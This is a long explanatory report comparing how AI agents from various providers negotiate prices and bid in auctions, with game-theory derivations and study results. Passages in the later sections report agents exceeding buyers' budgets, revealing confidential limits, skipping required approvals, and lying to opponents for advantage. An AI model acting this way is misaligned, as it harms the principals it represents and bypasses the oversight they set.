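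Making the first offer hardly mattered, although agents had read in their prompts that the proposer gets a larger share. Buyers got 54% when they went first and 53% when they didn't.

The split depended heavily on which company made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu also paired the three flagship models with each other. The table gives the buyer's share, averaged over the same range of conditions.

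| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro sells** | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66% | 79% | 91% |

When two models swap roles, the buyer's share of the gain changes by 7 to 18 percentage points. For example, a Gemini buyer got 79% from a Qwen seller, but a Qwen buyer got 61% from a Gemini seller. Differences in capability within one model family have about as large an effect. GPT-5-mini got 35% when buying from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when buying from GPT-5-mini.

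Liang and Xu call Gemini the strongest model in mixed pairs, partly because its buyers averaged 67%. That average includes talks with Qwen3-Max's soft sellers, which Qwen's own buyers didn't face in the mixed pairs. Against any given seller in the table, Qwen was the best buyer, though its talks with GPT and Gemini sellers were slow, averaging more than four rounds. Qwen was also the worst seller of the three models, so a firm choosing an agent should ask how the model performs in the role it will play and against the opponents it will meet.

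The differences between providers persisted when Liang and Xu removed the messages and let agents exchange only numbers, so they aren't due only to persuasive language. Some models' shares did change. The share won by GPT-4o-mini's buyers rose from 40% to 64%, while that of Gemini 3 Pro's buyers fell from 54% to 50%. The study doesn't establish why the providers differ, because their training data and methods differ in many ways at once.

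### Patience as a setting

In Rubinstein's model, a discount factor measures how much a player actually loses from delay. When a person delegates, the agent bargains with whatever discount factor its prompt contains. Liang and Xu call the person's actual factor *economic patience* and the one in the prompt *strategic patience*. A buyer who urgently needs parts has low economic patience but can still instruct an agent to bargain as though the buyer could wait.

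The formula shows why it is tempting to exaggerate patience. Suppose both principals have a true factor of 0.8, so the seller gets $22.22 when she goes first. If she delegates strategically by having her agent bargain with a factor of 0.95, and the buyer's agent knows it, she gets $33.33. She loses nothing by exaggerating, because the agents still agree in the first round.

Liang and Xu tested it by keeping the opponent's factor at 0.9 and setting the agent's at 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. They then used the principal's true factor to calculate what the principal would earn. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the principal the most as sellers if the prompt exaggerated it to 0.9. As buyers, four models did best with the true factor, three with a higher one and two with a lower one.

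When the true discount factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers with the honest setting, but five did better as buyers with a setting that understated their patience. GPT-5-mini's buyers earned about $234 more per negotiation with a setting of 0.7 than with 0.9. Under Rubinstein's formula, understating patience never helps, so a principal would have to test the particular model to find out whether it does. Liang and Xu report average gains from choosing the best setting of about $75 for buyers and $18 for sellers, but these are probably too high because they picked the best of three settings after seeing the results.

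Liang and Xu report that the prompted factors account for 90% of the explained variation in how agents divided the surplus. But the four variables in that analysis (patience, model tier, type of buyer and who went first) explained only 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of it. The analysis left out the model provider, which may account for much of the rest.

If exaggerating patience helps one principal, both have reason to try it. When both agents use a discount factor of 0.95, the first proposer gets $20.51, so most of the advantage cancels out. If both agents claim perfect patience, their discount factors are 1 and Rubinstein's formula becomes zero divided by zero. Every division is then an equilibrium, and the agents have no reason to agree in one round rather than another, although their principals still lose from delay. If there were a known final round, the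 theory would again predict one division, in which the side that makes the last offer takes everything.

In the closest test, Liang and Xu removed every mention of discounting from the prompts for 540 negotiations. The models captured 94.9% of the surplus, almost the same as the 95.2% they captured when both discount factors were 0.9, but they took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39. Buyers got 40% with OpenAI's models, 49% with Google's and 73% with Alibaba's. Theory without a deadline allows any division, but the models' habits still produced much the same divisions as they did with discounting.

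Liang and Xu varied one agent's patience while holding the other's fixed, so they didn't study what happens when each principal sets their agent's patience with the other in mind. Both agents also knew both discount factors, whereas a real opponent wouldn't see the prompt and might not believe a claim of patience. *GLEE* (2024), an earlier test in which language models play Rubinstein's game, includes versions where players don't know each other's discount factors.

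The benchmark's formulas assume that talks have no deadline, but the agents had ten rounds. This makes little difference when one side is very impatient, but more when both factors are 0.9, as the $13.71 in the bicycle example shows. The study also left out the approvals and cost checks that firms put around real purchasing agents. It gave both sides nothing if the talks failed, whereas real suppliers have other customers and real buyers have other suppliers. In Nash's solution, a second buyer at $76 raised the bicycle's price by $8.

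## What happens to the person with the weaker agent?

The profits in Liang and Xu's supply contracts were imaginary, so nobody lost money when a weaker model made a bad deal. In its Project Deal experiment, Anthropic had agents trade its employees' real belongings and chose at random who got the weaker agent.

### A market in an office

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco each talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic gave each of them $100 to spend and turned the interviews into instructions for the agents, which then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone.

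Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to hand over the goods. Participants answered a survey before learning which market was real and how the four differed.

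People made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant made between five and six. Anthropic also compared the prices of items that sold in more than one market. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and interested agents bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

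Some comparisons are less solid. Items were about seven percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057). People were assigned agents at random, but the agents then chose which deals to make. Anthropic notes that if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the price estimates may overstate its advantage in bargaining. A seller may not care about the distinction, since finding a keen buyer is part of the agent's job.

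Instructions about how to bargain made no detectable difference. Some people asked their agents to be friendly, and one wrote "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic controlled for that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive sellers weren't more likely to sell. In Project Swap, Anthropic again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. But prompts mattered a great deal in the MIT competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, where every agent used the same model.

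The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and at least one told Claude that he didn't want to seem like a haggler. Both models also came from the same company. Project Deal is therefore good evidence that a weaker agent can cost its principal money, but a poor guide to how much it would cost against a firm trying hard to win.

### Whether people notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with their Opus deals, but the difference was not significant. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

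Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the disadvantage itself. With 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is compatible with no preference, but also with three-quarters of people preferring Opus. The fairness scores are also hard to interpret. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku agent that overpaid when buying and undercharged when selling would still get an average score of about 4.

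People could also have good reasons to prefer the Haiku result. They were ranking sets of goods, and someone might rather have the right bicycle at a poor price than the wrong one at a good price. Opus did make such mistakes. In the real market, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Still, people are unlikely to notice that a weaker agent got them a worse deal. The folding bicycle's owner could learn that it might have sold for $65 instead of $38 only because Anthropic ran the market four times. An ordinary seller sees one price, and if it is above the lowest she would accept, the sale looks like a success.

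### How large the losses can get

An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found larger losses, mostly for sellers. In it, nine models haggled over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

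DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators in the study, served as the strong agent. When it dealt with a copy of itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. The weak agents were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1's copy did when buying from it, and accepted 7% to 14% less when selling to it.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes the 14% as lost profit, but it is a percentage of the price, so the percentage of profit lost was larger. Suppose a dealer buys a car for $16,000 and usually sells it for $20,000. A price 14% lower reduces the $4,000 profit by $2,800, or 70%. These comparisons also cover only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so they leave out whatever the weak agents lost when talks failed.

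Some agents went over their buyers' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so at a rate of 11.8% and GPT-3.5 at 6.3%, while the other models stayed below 5%. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. Agents with larger budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts, and some revealed their budget and then paid more than the list price.

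Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5, from 2022. Even the newest, such as o3, came out in early 2025. Newer models still exceed their instructions. Liu (2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench in *Faithful Delegates?* and tested 17 models from 2025 and 2026 that anyone can download. Of the agreements they reached, 48% involved a breach of at least one duty to the principal, such as revealing a confidential fact or failing to ask for a required approval. The rate ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst.

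If an agent reveals its principal's limit, Liu's scripted opponent offers exactly that and won't move. One sentence revealing the limit reduced a simple rule-based agent's gain from 70% of what was achievable to nothing. Liu describes the script as deliberately harsher than today's language-model opponents, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. Liu also turned off extended reasoning in models that allow this, so they might behave better in normal use.

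How much a weak agent loses also depends on its opponent. In December 2026, Yale publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported the analysis without naming the models, but the description matches a tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, an April 2026 paper by Dirk Bergemann and colleagues at Yale. That tournament used o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken.

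Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. In 200 of these, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the agents should have walked away. They nearly always did, unless o3 was the buyer. GPT-4.1 sold below its limit to o3 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. When o3 was also the seller, it never sold below its limit. A firm that tested its selling agent only against buyers other than o3 would have seen almost none of these mistakes.

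In the other 400 listings, a deal could benefit both sides. The table shows each model's average share of the surplus in its deals and, in brackets, its average share with failed talks counted as zero.

| | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 47% (46%) | 77% (74%) |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 45% (43%) | 73% (67%) |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 35% (33%) | 50% (46%) |
| **GPT-4.1** | 34% (32%) | 58% (55%) |
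| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 24% (21%) | 58% (55%) |

Sellers did better than buyers partly because they posted the opening price. The buyer did worst when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, getting only 11.6% of the surplus. In the bicycle sale, where the limits are $60 and $100, that would mean a price of about $95.

### A larger total or a larger share

A better agent can help its principal by completing sales that would otherwise fail, which also benefits the other side. It can also win more of the surplus in each sale, but the other side loses whatever the principal gains this way.

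Most of the advantage in the Yale tournament came from getting better prices rather than closing more deals. Counting failed talks, o3 won 46% of the surplus as a buyer and Gemini 2.5 Flash won 21%, a gap of 25 points. If Flash had closed as many deals as o3 at Flash's usual prices, it would have won about 24%. So roughly 3 of the 25 points came from lost deals, and the other 22 came from worse prices and went to the sellers.

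As a buyer, Flash gave up an average of 67% of its remaining surplus per round, compared with 47% for o3, and it ended talks sooner than any other model. It also closed fewer deals, 86% compared with o3's 98%. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then made the fastest concessions. The high opening left room to find out how much a particular buyer would pay, and the concessions kept the buyer in the talks.

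Hard bargaining can also lose deals. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found that the agents that won the most per deal sometimes held out until the talks collapsed. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller but closed fewer deals than average, so GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the largest total profits as sellers. o3 closed many more deals at Yale, possibly because the Yale prompts included expert advice on openings and concessions, while Zhu, Sun and colleagues deliberately did little to refine theirs.

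Project Deal gives little sign that stronger agents increased the total number of deals. Of the 782 deals across its four markets, 186 came from the real one, where everyone had Opus. The other three averaged 199, although two of them included Haiku agents. Some of the extra deals that Opus made for its principals may have been deals that Haiku's principals missed.

When price is the only issue, agents can raise the total gain only by making more sales, but with several issues they can also trade concessions. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured the total gain and each side's share separately, using cases from a business school's negotiation course. In a job negotiation with several issues, pairs of MBA students scored 0.87 on a normalized measure of the total gain. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.96, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the strong agent in Project Deal, scored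 0.80, significantly worse than the students.

Students also negotiated against GPT-5 directly. When they sold it a property and negotiated only the price, GPT-5 won 60% of the surplus. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students won 54%, which was not statistically different from an even split. The students had just been coached on this kind of problem, and GPT-5 had extra software to help it plan. *PieArena* presents both results as evidence that agents match or outperform trained students. The property result is clearer, but GPT-5 always played the buyer, so some of its advantage may have come from the role.

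### Does the stronger agent win?

The claim is partly true by definition. Zhu, Sun and colleagues chose their strong and weak agents by how well those agents had negotiated in the same study, and the Yale paper ranks models by the surplus they won. A buyer can't tell from either ranking whether a model that is better at mathematics or programming will also get a better price.

There is some evidence that the person with the weaker agent will get a worse deal, at least when both models come from the same company. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that larger models got better prices whether buying or selling. Opus did better than Haiku, and in Liang and Xu's study GPT-5.2 earned more than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. Liu found that larger models in a family tended to serve their principals better, but none of the trends was statistically significant. The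 pattern is less reliable across companies, since a model's provider can matter more than its capability.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst buyer in the Yale tournament but did about as well as GPT-4.1 as a seller. In the supply negotiations, Qwen3-Max was also stronger in one role than the other.

Training can make up for a model's smaller size. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to sell to several buyers at once. It closed 83% of its deals, won 70% of the available surplus, and scored higher overall than 12 general-purpose models, one of which had a trillion parameters. The scoring heavily penalized breaking rules, which the small model had been trained to avoid, so the margin probably exaggerates its bargaining skill. Bergemann and colleagues got more mixed results from training two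 smaller models. Imitating a stronger negotiator roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error brought the number of deals back up but reduced their share somewhat.

Lying may also help a little. In *PieArena*, models that lied more than their opponents tended to win a slightly larger share. Lying rates ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

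### Equal agents, disclosure and fixed rules

Project Deal's estimates suggest why people might pay for better agents even if the upgrade does them little good. An Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45, so if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by only 23 cents. Suppose Opus costs each side an extra $1 per deal. The table shows each side's gain or loss compared with both using Haiku, with the seller first.

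| | Buyer keeps Haiku | Buyer pays for Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller keeps Haiku** | 0, 0 | −2.45, 1.45 |
| **Seller pays for Opus** | 1.68, −2.68 | −0.77, −1.23 |

Paying for Opus is a dominant strategy for both, but both end up worse off than if neither paid, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out any sales that better agents would add. It also relies on Anthropic's estimation method, which assumes that the two effects can be added together.

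Giving everyone the same agent would remove this contest but wouldn't guarantee an even split. When o3 bargained with itself in the Yale tournament, the seller won 68% of the surplus. People would still differ in what they told their agents, and in the used-car experiment those differences were enough to produce very unequal results.

Improving the weaker agents may be more practical. The extra software in *PieArena* tracks what each side seems to want and plans each round. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score in the job negotiation from 0.80 to 0.90 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.75 to 0.86, while GPT-5 gained only 0.01. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students. Sharing such tools would raise the total when there are several issues to trade. It would do less for a buyer haggling over price alone, because GPT-5 with the same software still took most of the surplus from the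 students.

Jiaxin Pei, who worked on *The Automated but Risky Game*, told Stanford HAI that firms should be more open about their use of AI, and that this might require new policy. If a shopper knew that the store's agent was much stronger than her own, she could negotiate herself or buy elsewhere. She couldn't learn this from the model's name, so results from tests of the model as a seller would be more useful. Disclosing her own agent could hurt her, since a store that learned it was weak could hold out for a higher price.

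Fixed rules can prevent the worst outcomes without making the agents equal. A marketplace could reject any sale that breaks either side's limit, which would have blocked both the $900 iPhone and the loss-making sales that o3 extracted from GPT-4.1. But the marketplace couldn't make a limit secret again once an agent had revealed it. When Liu added a safeguard in code to one model, the share of negotiations it handled faithfully hardly rose. Providers could also restrain the stronger agent. According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. But a person whose agent held back this way might prefer a less scrupulous competitor.

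A fixed price goes further, because it makes skill at haggling irrelevant. If the marketplace set the bicycle's price at $80, the buyer with the $100 limit would save $20 whether his agent was Opus or Haiku. But a buyer with a $75 limit would miss a deal that the seller would gladly have made, and in most shops the seller sets the fixed price.

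## How should agents bid in auctions, and how do they bid?

An auction avoids the drawback of a fixed price by letting competing buyers set the price. Suppose the bicycle's seller, whose limit is $60, finds one buyer who would pay up to $100 and another who would pay up to $76. In a *first-price* auction, each buyer submits one secret bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays that bid. In a *second-price* auction, the higher bidder still wins but pays the other buyer's bid. If both buyers bid their limits in a second-price auction, the bicycle sells for $76.

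In a first-price auction, buyers should bid below their limits, because winning with a bid equal to the limit brings no gain. To see how far below, suppose there are two buyers, each buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the rival bids half of hers. A bid of *b* beats her with probability *b*/50, so a buyer with limit *v* can expect to gain (*v* − *b*)*b*/50. This is highest when *b* is *v*/2. Bidding half the limit is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both buyers to do so. With *n* buyers, the equilibrium bid is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the limit.

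To find that bid, an agent has to know how many rivals it faces and how likely each possible limit is. It also has to expect its rivals to reason the same way. The formula assumes that all bidders are indifferent to risk.

### Why honest bids win in a second-price auction

A buyer in a second-price auction needs none of this knowledge. Let *v* be the buyer's limit and *h* the highest bid from anyone else. If the buyer wins, the price is *h*, whatever the buyer bid.

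- If *h* is below *v*, winning brings a gain, and a bid of *v* wins. A lower bid can only lose the sale.
- If *h* is above *v*, winning brings a loss, and a bid of *v* loses. A higher bid can only win at too high a price.

Bidding *v* is thus a dominant strategy. The economist William Vickrey published this argument in 1961. In the example with two random limits, the seller's expected price is $33.33 under both the first-price and second-price rules, because buyers bid only half their limits under the first-price rule.

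By the revelation principle, which Myerson and Satterthwaite used to study bargaining, a coordinator can also turn any equilibrium of an auction into one where buyers report their limits honestly. In the first-price auction above, it would bid half the reported limit for each buyer. But it would have to know which equilibrium the buyers would have played without it, and they would have to trust it with their limits. Honesty is guaranteed to be a buyer's best choice here only if the other buyer is honest too, whereas in a second-price auction it is best whatever the others do.

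The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, or VCG, extends the second-price idea to several items. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, then charges each bidder for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose a web page has two advertising slots that bring 100 and 50 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $8 and $4. The table compares VCG with the *generalized second-price auction*, in which each winner pays the next-highest bid for each click.

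| Value of a click | Slot | VCG payment | Generalized second-price payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$10** | 100 clicks | $600 | $800 |
| **$8** | 50 clicks | $200 | $200 |
| **$4** | None | $0 | $0 |

Suppose three advertisers value a click at $10, $8 and $4, and bid for two ad slots that get 100 and 50 clicks. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction charges each bidder the value that the others lose because it takes part. Without the $10 advertiser, the other two would get clicks worth $800 and $200. With it, they get clicks worth $400 in total, so it pays the $600 difference. A bidder's gain under VCG equals the total value of the chosen allocation minus an amount its own bid can't affect. VCG chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids, so a bidder does best by bidding honestly. Honest bidding isn't always best in the generalized second-price auction, where each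 advertiser pays the next-highest bid for each click. If the others bid honestly, the $10 advertiser gains $200 by bidding $10, but if it bids $7 it gets the smaller slot for $200 and gains $300.

These proofs assume that a bidder knows what each item is worth to it, wants the largest difference between value and payment, and can afford its bids. They also treat each auction in isolation. An agent may not know what an item is worth, as with the books in Project Swap, and a second-price auction does not protect someone whose agent honestly bids the wrong value. Advertising software is designed to pursue a goal other than the largest difference between value and payment.

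### Software that spends its savings

*Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* describes *autobidding* as the prevalent way to manage advertising campaigns (2026). An advertiser gives the software a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible, and a limit, such as a daily budget or an average cost per sale. The *autobidder* then calculates a bid whenever an advertising slot comes up. Google researchers review the theory in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024). They note that advertisers often find it hard to express the value of a sale in money, so many autobidders maximize the value they win instead of value minus payment. In symbols, the autobidder maximizes

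Σ *vⱼxⱼ* subject to Σ *vⱼxⱼ* ≥ *τ* Σ *pⱼ*

where *xⱼ* is 1 if it wins auction *j* and 0 if it doesn't, *vⱼ* is the value of winning, *pⱼ* is the payment and *τ* is the required return on spending. If *τ* is 1, the autobidder may spend as much in total as the value it wins. The limit applies to the total, so a bargain in one auction can pay for a loss in another.

Suppose two advertisers use such software in separate second-price auctions for two items.

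| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Value to A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Value to B** | 1 | 0.1 |

With honest bids, B gets item 1 free and A gets item 2 for 0.1, for a total value of 2. But B's autobidder has spent nothing to win a value of 1, so it can afford to buy more. It multiplies all its bids by 11, which raises its bid for item 2 to 1.1 and beats A's bid of 1. B now wins both items and pays 1 in total, which is within its limit because the items are worth 1.1 to it. A's autobidder can't win item 2 back because it would have to pay 1.1 for something worth 1. The total value falls from 2 to 1.1.

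B may be poorly served too if it cares about profit, because the autobidder has earned it 0.1 and honest bidding would have earned it 1. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) points out that, in general, bidding one's values without a multiplier under VCG always gives the highest utility but usually doesn't win the most value. The auctioneer's revenue rises from 0.1 to 1, which is awkward when the advertising platform runs both the auction and the autobidder, as it often does.

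The loss in this example is close to the worst possible. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) proves that in equilibrium autobidders achieve at least half the total value that a central planner could. When advertisers have budgets, the proof uses *liquid welfare*, which counts each advertiser's value only up to the amount it could pay. Both measures treat payments as transfers, so they don't show how advertisers and the platform share the value.

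A short argument gives the bound for advertisers without budgets. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) builds its proof on the inequality

2 × value ≥ value + revenue ≥ best possible value

The left side holds because no autobidder may pay more than the value it wins. For the right side, if the advertiser who would get an item in the best allocation wins it, that advertiser's value for the item is part of the total. If that advertiser loses, the winner pays at least the advertiser's bid, which is no lower than its value, so revenue covers that value. In the example, value and revenue add up to 2.1, just above the best possible 2. If item 2 is worth only 0.01 to B, a multiplier of 101 wins it and the total value falls to 1.01, so this auction cannot guarantee more than one half.

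### Can a different auction do better?

First-price auctions have the same worst case when autobidders can choose every bid separately. B can offer almost nothing for item 1, which nobody else wants, and slightly more than 1 for item 2. If B must multiply all its values by the same number, it can't do this, because raising the multiplier also raises what it pays for item 1. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues reports that first-price auctions then achieve the full value if advertisers have return targets but no budgets.

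For the generalized second-price auction, which search engines have long used in various forms, the survey lists no finite limit on losses under a loose definition of equilibrium. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* uses a narrower definition and proves that the auction achieves at least half the best possible value, the same guarantee as VCG.

A platform that can predict advertisers' values can also set minimum prices. If it charges at least 90% of each winner's value in the example, B has to pay 0.9 for item 1. B then can't afford item 2, so A gets it and the total value returns to 2, but most of that value goes to the platform. Randomizing the auction also helps, and it doesn't require predictions. With two bidders, one auction that sometimes gives the item to the lower bidder guarantees about 1/1.9 of the best possible total value, and a first-price version guarantees 1/1.8.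 In 2024, the survey listed it as an open question whether any such auction beats one half for every fixed number of bidders.

All these guarantees describe equilibria, which autobidders may never reach. Even an approximate equilibrium is computationally intractable to find in the worst case, and with three autobidders, simple updating rules can produce bids that cycle forever. Some guarantees hold even if bids never settle. For example, the survey describes a common method that adjusts bids to keep spending in line with a budget and achieves at least half the best possible liquid welfare.

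Advertisers may also misstate their limits to influence the outcome. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* studies first-price auctions in which advertisers choose their budgets and other limits with their rivals in mind. When no advertiser can gain by changing its choice, the auction still achieves at least half the best possible liquid welfare.

### Bidders that learn from regret

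An agent can also undermine a second-price auction while pursuing exactly what the theory assumes. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, study agents that maximize value minus payment but learn how to bid from experience. Like the agents in their duopoly, each one minimizes its *regret*, which after *T* auctions is

max over *b* of Σ [*u*(*b*, others' bids) − *u*(its actual bid, others' bids)]

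where *u* is the agent's gain in one auction, the sum runs over all *T*, and *b* is a single bid used throughout. The average per auction falls to zero in the long run. One popular method, *multiplicative weights*, chooses bids at random and gives more weight to those that would have earned more.

Suppose two such agents compete repeatedly for the same kind of item, which is worth 1 to the first agent's user and 0.5 to the second's. The first agent soon always bids above 0.5 and wins. From then on, every bid the second agent is allowed to make loses, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5 instead of settling at its user's true value of 0.5. The first agent pays about 0.27 on average, but would have paid 0.5 if both had bid honestly.

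As in the duopoly, users now have a reason to lie to their own agents. Suppose the first user's true value is 0.4. If she reports it honestly, her agent always loses, but if she reports 1, it always wins and pays about 0.27, so she gains about 0.13 each time. Vickrey's proof still holds for each separate bid, but she is choosing a report, which shapes what the other agent learns over thousands of auctions. The lie is risky if the other user lies too. A winner pays roughly half the loser's reported value or more, so she would lose money by beating a rival who reported much more than 0.8.

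A first-price auction removes the temptation to misreport. A losing agent keeps raising its bid as long as it could win at a profit, so the price rises to about the lower of the two reported values. In the example, a user with a true value of 0.4 who reported 1 would win at about 0.5 and lose 0.1 each time. Users therefore face the same incentives as in a second-price auction. The agents shade the bids for them, much like the coordinator in the revelation principle. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that honest reports are best for a broad class of learning methods, provided the pattern of bids settles down.

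The advice doesn't extend to every first-price auction. When two users who both value a click at 1 compete for two advertising slots, each again gains by misreporting. In equilibrium, one reports the highest possible value and the other reports about 0.54. Together they keep 89% of the value and leave the auctioneer 11%, compared with 31% when both are honest. If both report high values, both lose money.

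Second-price auctions may also work better in practice than in this model. Kolumbus and Nisan assume two agents with fixed values, and expect the auctioneer to lose less when many advertisers compete. They also cite earlier work in which agents learned to bid their true values after a long initial period of random bidding. This period gives the lower-value agent time to learn that its true value is its best bid before it begins to lose every auction. Payments between agents would cause further trouble, because the agent with the highest value can use small payments to teach the others to bid zero (*Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, 2024).

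### How language models bid

A language model can work out the dominant strategy from the rules, without playing thousands of rounds. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested whether models do this. Three copies of a model bid against each other in a single auction, each instructed to maximize its expected profit. In the auctions with *private values*, each bidder knew what the item was worth to it, a random amount from $0 to $49. In the auctions with a *common value*, the item was worth the same to everyone, but each bidder saw only an estimate that could be up to $20 too high or too low.

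The table gives the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The researchers estimated the human figures from published experiments, so these are approximate, especially for common values.

| | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 25% | 6% | 48% | 18% |
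| **GPT-4o** | 28% | 9% | 60% | 41% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 24% | 10% | 54% | 27% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 27% | 3% | 60% | 31% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30% | 15% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 38% | 55% | 54% | 32% |

GPT-5-mini, the only model in the study that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory recommends when values were private. It did much worse in common-value auctions, where the item, such as oil rights, is worth about the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much in advance. The highest bidder in these auctions is usually the one with the most optimistic estimate, so a bidder who ignores this tends to overpay, a mistake known as the *winner's curse*. The common-value results come from only about 30 bids for most models, but they suggest that bidding well in private-value auctions is weak evidence that a model will bid well in common-value ones.

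In second-price auctions with private values, people who depart from honest bidding mostly bid too much. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually made the same mistake, but GPT-4o bid too little in 81% of the cases where it departed from honest bidding, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in all of its cases. In first-price auctions, people and all three models mostly bid above the equilibrium.

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) helps explain the low bids. In its experiment, four older models wrote a short plan before bidding in a second-price auction. The most common plan was to bid a little below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible only in a first-price auction. GPT-4o stated this intention in 66% of its plans for first-price auctions and 68% for second-price auctions, so the payment rule seems to have made almost no difference.

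Bidding slightly below an item's value costs very little. Suppose a bidder values an item at $30 and faces two rivals who bid their true values, which are equally likely to be anything up to $50. Bidding $29 instead of $30 lowers the expected gain of $3.60 by about a cent. Bidding $20 lowers it to $2.67, a loss of about 26%. The models' occasional errors of $10 to $20 therefore matter more than their tendency to bid slightly below value.

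Zhu and colleagues reduced the errors by changing how the models bid. In an *ascending clock* auction, the price rises in steps and each bidder decides whether to stay in or drop out, until one is left. Bidders can easily see that it is safe to stay in until the price reaches the item's value to them, and doing so gives the same result as honest bids in a second-price auction. Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 below its value on average in sealed-bid auctions but dropped out only $0.30 below it in clock auctions. For GPT-4o, the gap fell from $3.30 to $0.50.

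Changes to the prompt had mixed effects. The table shows the average gap in dollars, in either direction, between the four older models' bids and the item's value in sealed second-price auctions.

| Addition to the prompt | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| **The possible outcomes, and what the winner pays in each** | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| **A statement that the bid decides whether one wins, not what one pays** | 3.20 | 1.95 |
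| **A request to consider the worst case** | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| **A request to think about the other bidders** | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| **An instruction to be averse to risk** | 3.20 | 4.71 |

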